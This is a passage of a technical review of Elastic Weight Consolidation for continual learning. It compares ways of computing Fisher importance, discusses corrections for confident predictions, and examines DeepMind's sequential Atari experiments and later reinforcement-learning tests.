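| Sampled | Draws one label per example from the network's predictions | 99.12% | 83.77% |
| Empirical | Uses the recorded label | 99.12% | 83.28% |
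| Batched | Uses recorded labels, but adds up the slopes of 128 examples before squaring | 99.11% | 83.38% |
| No penalty | | 85.41% | 69.53% |

Adding the slopes before squaring them is a mistake in principle, because slopes with opposite signs cancel. If two examples have slopes of 1 and −1, their average squared slope is 1, but the square of their sum is 0. The popular libraries Avalanche and PyCIL do this, and van de Ven thinks the batched version is probably the most common in continual learning research.

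All five versions greatly reduced forgetting. On Split CIFAR-10, the exact calculation scored 1.63 points higher than the empirical Fisher, but this lead is less certain because each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The choice of λ made a clearer difference. On Split MNIST, the best scores were about equal, but the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one did. A researcher who copies λ from another paper while using a different version could therefore make EWC look much worse than it is. Van de Ven recommends the exact calculation, with fewer examples if computing time is limited. On Split CIFAR-10, using 500 examples cut the total training time from 972 to 668 seconds and lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points.

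### Why confident predictions can lose their protection

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, blame EWC's poor class-incremental results on a weakness of the empirical Fisher. A classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts these scores into probabilities. If the correct class has probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to its logit is p − 1. At a probability of 0.99, the slope is −0.01, and its square is only 0.0001. Because the empirical Fisher is computed from squared slopes, it makes the weights behind a confident, correct answer appear almost irrelevant.

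Drawing labels from the network's own predictions gives a different answer. The correct label comes up 99% of the time, with a squared slope of 0.0001, and some other label comes up 1% of the time, with a squared slope of 0.99². The expected value is

0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099

This is 99 times as large as the value for the recorded label. A larger λ can't fully make up for the difference, because the amount of shrinkage depends on the network's confidence in each example. For an image whose correct class has probability 0.6, the squared slope is 0.16 with the recorded label and averages 0.24 with labels drawn from the network's predictions. The uncertain image therefore counts 1,600 times as much as the confident one in the empirical Fisher, but only 24 times as much in the exact Fisher.

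Liu and Chang fix this by reversing the sign of every logit, but only while calculating importance. With two classes, a probability of 0.99 for the correct class becomes 0.01, and the squared slope rises from 0.0001 to 0.98. Confident, correct answers now get the most protection. The result no longer estimates the curvature that the Bayesian derivation calls for, so the method has to be justified by test results.

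Reversed logits greatly improved accuracy on ImageNet-Subset, a set of photographs in 100 classes. A network first learned 50 classes and then ten more tasks of five classes each. Its final accuracy over all 100 classes was 5.76% with EWC and 58.94% with reversed logits. A network that recognised only the newest five classes would score at most 5%, so EWC had retained almost nothing. Learning half the classes at the start favours methods that retain early knowledge. When Liu and Chang divided the classes equally into ten tasks, accuracy was 10.60% with EWC and 35.02% with reversed logits.

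Part of the gap may come from λ, because reversing the logits makes the penalty much stronger overall. For images of one class in another data set, CIFAR-100, the total importance of that class's final-layer weights rose about 190-fold, from 0.219 to 41.38. A fair comparison therefore needs a separate λ for each method. Liu and Chang tested how λ affects their own method but published no such test for plain EWC. They also built their experiments on PyCIL, whose batched calculation needs an especially large λ.

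### Removing the effect of gradient size

In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) tuned EWC and reversed logits separately. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renderings of 200 kinds of object, the best λ was about 333 for EWC and 3 for reversed logits, and EWC scored higher, with 59.81% against 56.87%. Reversed logits did much better than EWC at labelling every pixel of a photograph, scoring 0.308 against 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correction can help, but its large gains on ImageNet-Subset don't carry over to every problem.

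Wiest also derives the empirical-Fisher penalty without Bayes' rule. Suppose new training should leave the loss on every old example unchanged. If it moves the weights by small amounts δᵢ, the loss on example n changes by approximately Σᵢ gₙ,ᵢ δᵢ, where gₙ,ᵢ is the slope of that example's loss with respect to weight i. Squaring this change, averaging over the examples and ignoring interactions between weights gives the penalty

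Σᵢ (average of gₙ,ᵢ²) δᵢ²

The average squared slope is the empirical Fisher when the loss is the negative log probability of the recorded label. This argument requires neither a prior nor a Gaussian. It also shows that the problem with confident predictions arises outside classification too. When the network already fits an example well, small changes in its output barely alter the loss on that example, so the penalty does little to protect its answer, even though later training could still ruin it.

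As a remedy, Wiest divides each example's squared slopes by sₙ + τ, where sₙ is the squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the network's outputs and τ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a two-class problem, the image with probability 0.99 has sₙ = 0.0002. Without τ, its contribution for the correct logit becomes 0.0001/0.0002 = 0.5. The image with probability 0.6 contributes 0.16/0.32 = 0.5, so the two images now count equally. With τ included, examples whose sₙ is far below τ still lose most of their protection.

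Wiest trained small networks on two-class data after flipping 5% of the labels. Under the empirical Fisher, EWC mainly protected the networks' behaviour on the mislabelled examples. The networks fitted these examples badly, and they supplied 78% of the total importance. After the division, they supplied only 5%.

For the main test on ImageNet-R, Wiest chose λ on separate validation images and ran each method with ten different class orders. Average final accuracy rose from 64.16% with EWC to 66.16% with the correction, a gain of 2.00 points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). Training without a penalty reached 28.08%, and training on all classes together reached 81.99%. Drawing labels from the network's predictions gave 64.77%, which was not clearly better than the empirical Fisher. EWC and the corrected version both did best at the largest λ Wiest tried, so a wider search might have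 changed the gap between them.

The correction didn't help a language model. Wiest trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion weights, on three tasks from a benchmark called TRACE, running each of the six task orders twice. The average final score was 0.5703 with EWC, 0.5692 with the correction and 0.5697 with no penalty, while training on the three tasks together gave 0.6391. A variant that also gives more weight to examples with unusual gradients had scored 0.6272 against EWC's 0.5972 in an earlier study, but that study chose its settings using the same scores it reported. In the later test, which replaced one of the three tasks and chose settings on separate data, the variant scored 0.5646.

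## Tests on ten Atari games learned in sequence

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested EWC with reinforcement learning on Atari 2600 games, which they considered far more demanding than the image tests. The image tests used fixed sets of examples with known answers. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent has no such answers and must work out which actions bring the most reward over time by trying them and seeing the results. Its data also change as it learns, because its actions affect what it sees next.

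Their agent was a variant of the deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind published in 2015. A DQN takes in the last four screens of a game and outputs a value for each possible action. The value is the total reward the network predicts if the agent takes that action and plays well afterwards, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Atkinson, McCane and colleagues (2018), in *Pseudo-Rehearsal*, give the loss for a single step, which amounts to

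(r + γ · max Q′(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

Here Q(s, a) is the predicted value of taking action a in situation s, r is the reward that followed, and γ, set to 0.99, is the discount on later rewards. The middle term is the highest value that Q′, an older copy of the network, assigns to any action in the next situation, s′. Training uses random samples from a replay buffer, a store of the agent's recent experience.

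### The schedule of games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues started with 19 games on which a separately trained DQN could reach human level within 50 million frames, so a poor score was more likely to come from learning games in sequence than from a game's difficulty. They drew ten sets of ten games and ran each set with four random seeds. The agent played the games in random order, in long stretches, and returned to the same games several times. At regular intervals they tested it on all ten games, without letting it train during the tests.

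Whenever the game changed, Kirkpatrick and colleagues estimated the Fisher information from 100 mini-batches of 32 experiences each and added a penalty anchored at the current weights. They set the penalty's strength, λ, to 400 after a search over settings. The penalty protected a game only after the agent had seen 20 million frames of it. The published curves run to 500 million frames, or 50 million per game if the ten games had equal shares, so a large part of the training was unprotected.

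### What the agent had besides EWC

The network had about four times as many weights as a standard DQN, because its last convolutional layer had twice as many filters and its fully connected layer twice as many units. Each game also had its own biases and gains. In game c, unit i of a layer computed

yᵢ = (Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢᶜ) gᵢᶜ

where x is the layer's input. All games shared the weights W, but the bias b and the gain g were specific to the game. A gain of zero switches a unit off in one game and leaves it available to the others. These extra numbers were few compared with the shared weights, but they allowed the network to use its units in different combinations for different games.

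The agent kept a separate replay buffer for each game it recognised. (The arXiv appendix gives the buffer's size as 500,000 experiences in the text and 50,000 in the table of settings.) Each game also had its own exploration timer, so the agent didn't go back to acting at random when a familiar game returned.

These parts work only if the agent can tell which game it is playing. Kirkpatrick and colleagues explain in the PNAS manuscript that EWC needs the same information to select which penalties apply and which one to update when the game changes.

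### How the agent recognised a game

The agent identified games with a version of the Forget Me Not process, which Kieran Milan, one of the EWC authors, and colleagues had published in 2016. It works from the screen alone:

1. For each known game, the module keeps a statistical model of how often each pixel takes each brightness, on a screen reduced to 42 × 42 pixels.
2. When a new screen arrives, the module calculates how probable that screen is under each model. It combines the result with its previous estimate of which game is running, allowing a small chance that the game has just changed. The most probable game becomes the label.
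3. Within a short window of time, every model updates on the incoming screens. At the end of the window, only the model that fits the current game keeps its update, and the others return to their earlier state. Each model therefore specialises in one game.
4. One blank model is always in reserve. If it explains the screens better than the existing models do, the module registers a new game and creates another blank.

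The module treats pixels as independent, so small differences in their probabilities multiply across the screen. If one model gives each of the 1,764 pixels a probability 1% higher than another model does, it gives the whole screen a probability about 42 million times as high. This suits Atari games, which look very different from one another, but would be less useful for tasks that share the same scenery and differ only in their goal.

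### Results

Kirkpatrick and colleagues rescaled the score in each game so that 0 meant random play and 1 meant human level. They capped each score at 1 and added up the scores for all ten games, for a maximum of 10. With plain training, the agent never learned to play more than one game and its total stayed below 1, but with EWC it learned to play several. The paper shows the totals as curves and gives no final number in the text.

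Capping each game's score at human level prevents one very high score from dominating the total, but it also hides some forgetting. If an agent's score on a game drops from five times human level to human level, the total stays the same.

Giving the agent the true game labels improved its total score only modestly, and it still did not match ten separately trained DQNs. Mistakes in recognising games therefore explain little of what it failed to learn. Later researchers have often not required the agent to recognise tasks. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), for example, the EWC agent receives the task boundaries, in sequences of up to 15 tasks.

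### How much of the gain came from EWC

How much of the gap between the two agents is due to EWC depends on whether they differed in other ways. In the DeepMind post, Kirkpatrick and colleagues label the comparison agent's curve "no penalty", which suggests that they removed only EWC. But in the paper they describe this agent as relying on plain gradient descent, as in the original DQN work, and do not specify whether it had the larger network, the game-specific gains and biases or the separate buffers. If it lacked them, the gap reflects the combined effect of EWC and these additions. They also report no test of EWC without the additions.

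The schedule of repeated visits also helped. The two curves began to separate only when the agent returned to protected games, so the totals combine what it remembered with what it learned on later visits. If a game's buffer kept its contents between visits, the agent also trained on old experience each time it returned. Storing a buffer for every game takes more memory as games are added, which was an objection Kirkpatrick and colleagues raised against replay.

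Atkinson and colleagues removed some of this help. Their agents learned Road Runner, then Boxing, then James Bond, without returning to earlier games or using game-specific weights. A fresh network learned each game for 20 million frames, and a long-term network then spent another 20 million learning to reproduce its values. The long-term network forgot considerably more with EWC than with Atkinson and colleagues' own method, which rehearses artificial screens from earlier games. With that method, final scores averaged 22,042 on Road Runner, 82 on Boxing and 468 on James Bond, compared with 18,257, 72 and 577 for DQNs trained separately on each game.

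In an easier version, the long-term network had to retain only which actions to choose, not their values, and it trained for 5 million frames per game. With EWC, the network retained the earlier games, though Atkinson and colleagues ran this test with only one seed. Returning to earlier games and using game-specific weights are therefore not essential for EWC to work on a short sequence. They may still have mattered in DeepMind's experiment, which was longer and required the network to retain values.

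### Fisher information for a network that predicts values

EWC's derivation assumes that the loss is a negative log probability. A DQN's squared error is not one, so it needs an interpretation. One option is to treat each predicted value as the mean of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The negative log probability of a target y is then ½(y − Q)² plus a constant, which has the same form as the DQN loss. The Fisher information becomes

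Fᵢ = average over situations of Σₐ (∂Q(s, a)/∂θᵢ)²

Under this interpretation, a weight is important if changing it changes the predicted values. Atkinson and colleagues use this formula, and *Continual World* (2021), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, makes the same Gaussian assumption for its value network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues do not say which interpretation they used.

The formula doesn't depend on how well the network already fits an experience, so it avoids the weakness that the empirical Fisher has with confident classifications. But it is sensitive to the scale of the values. The DeepMind agent capped each reward at 1. With γ = 0.99, a game that gives a reward of 1 at every step still has values near 100, while a game that gives the same reward every ten steps has values near 10. If the slopes differ by the same factor of ten, the first game gets 100 times as much protection,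 and a single λ can't correct this. Atkinson and colleagues rescaled each game's Fisher information in their online EWC agent to reduce the problem.

The link to Bayes' rule is also looser than in classification, where the data are fixed, because a DQN's targets come partly from an older copy of the network and change during training.

### Adding noise to the weights

To find out why EWC fell short of separate DQNs, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested whether the Fisher information identified the right weights. They trained an agent on one game, added random noise to its weights at every time step and measured its score over ten full games. The published graph is for Breakout, and they report the same pattern for the other games they tried. They compared three kinds of noise:

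| Noise | Where it falls | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Equally on all weights | Most harmful |
| Inverse Fisher | Mostly on weights with low Fisher information | Less harmful |
| Null space | Only on weights that the Fisher information rates as irrelevant | As harmful as inverse-Fisher noise |

Inverse-Fisher noise harmed play less than uniform noise, which shows that the Fisher information helps identify which weights matter. But noise in the null space should have done no harm, and it did, so some of the weights rated as irrelevant must affect play. EWC would constrain these weights only very weakly, and learning a later game could then move them far enough to damage performance on an earlier one.

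The cause is probably not that EWC ignores interactions between weights. If a weight has zero Fisher information, a tiny change to it leaves every sampled output the same, and so does a combination of such tiny changes. Larger changes can still affect the output, because many networks use units that output zero for any negative input. If a unit's input is −0.1, a tiny change to its bias does nothing, but an increase of 0.5 turns it on. The sample of experiences may also have missed situations in which a weight matters. For image classifiers, Liu and Chang traced a similar underestimate of importance to vanishing gradients.

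Kirkpatrick and colleagues conclude that their method "under-estimates parameter uncertainty", which is easy to misread. In the Gaussian approximation, a weight's variance is the inverse of its Fisher information, so a weight rated as irrelevant has a very large variance. The noise test shows that the game restricts some of these weights more than their variance implies, so the method over-estimated their variance. The remark makes sense if "uncertainty" means doubt about the importance ratings themselves, since earlier in the same sentence they say they were over-confident that certain weights were unimportant.

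### Later tests on games and control tasks

Wrongly weak springs would cause forgetting, but later experiments found that EWC can also make new games hard to learn. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, trained agents on six Atari games, including Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. They measured how well an agent learned a new game after one to five others, as a percentage of the score from training on that game alone:

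| Games learned before | No protection | EWC | Online EWC | Progress & Compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117% | 55% | 53% | 127% |
| 2 | 125% | 53% | 53% | 129% |
| 3 | 117% | 53% | 49% | 125% |
| 4 | 105% | 50% | 50% | 129% |
| 5 | 98% | 54% | 57% | 128% |

Schwarz and colleagues attribute EWC's low scores to the accumulation of penalties, but the scores were already low after one game, when only one penalty existed, and they didn't keep falling. A single penalty seems to have been enough to restrict the network. The similarity of the tasks also mattered. On 3D mazes that differed only in layout, earlier training helped online EWC learn a new maze, though less than it helped an unprotected network.

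Their own method, Progress & Compress, uses two networks. The first learns the new game without any penalty, and the table shows its scores. The second then learns to imitate the first, while online EWC protects its performance on the earlier games. The method therefore still uses EWC, but not during the initial learning of a new game, when EWC does the most harm.

*CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021) tested new implementations of these methods on the same six games, with two visits to each. On its measure of forgetting, where higher is worse, an unprotected agent scored 5.6, online EWC 3.9 and EWC 0.7. CLEAR, which replays stored experience, scored 1.1. EWC had the lowest score, but its agent failed to learn the later games and so had less to forget. CLEAR was better overall at remembering old games and learning new ones, using a buffer of 25 million frames.

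EWC's low forgetting did not carry over to Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. When Powers and colleagues tested agents on unseen levels, EWC scored 2.5 for forgetting, slightly worse than the unprotected agent's 2.2.

Two recent studies combined EWC with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and does not reuse old experience. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), EWC reduced forgetting, but performance on earlier tasks still fell as the agent learned new ones, and changing EWC's settings made no significant difference. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that EWC raised backward transfer, the change in performance on old tasks after training on new ones, compared with plain PPO, but it remained negative at every setting tested. In the same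 experiments, an agent with an ordinary replay buffer could retain earlier tasks while the buffer still held enough of their data, which suggests that the separate buffers in DeepMind's agent may have mattered too.
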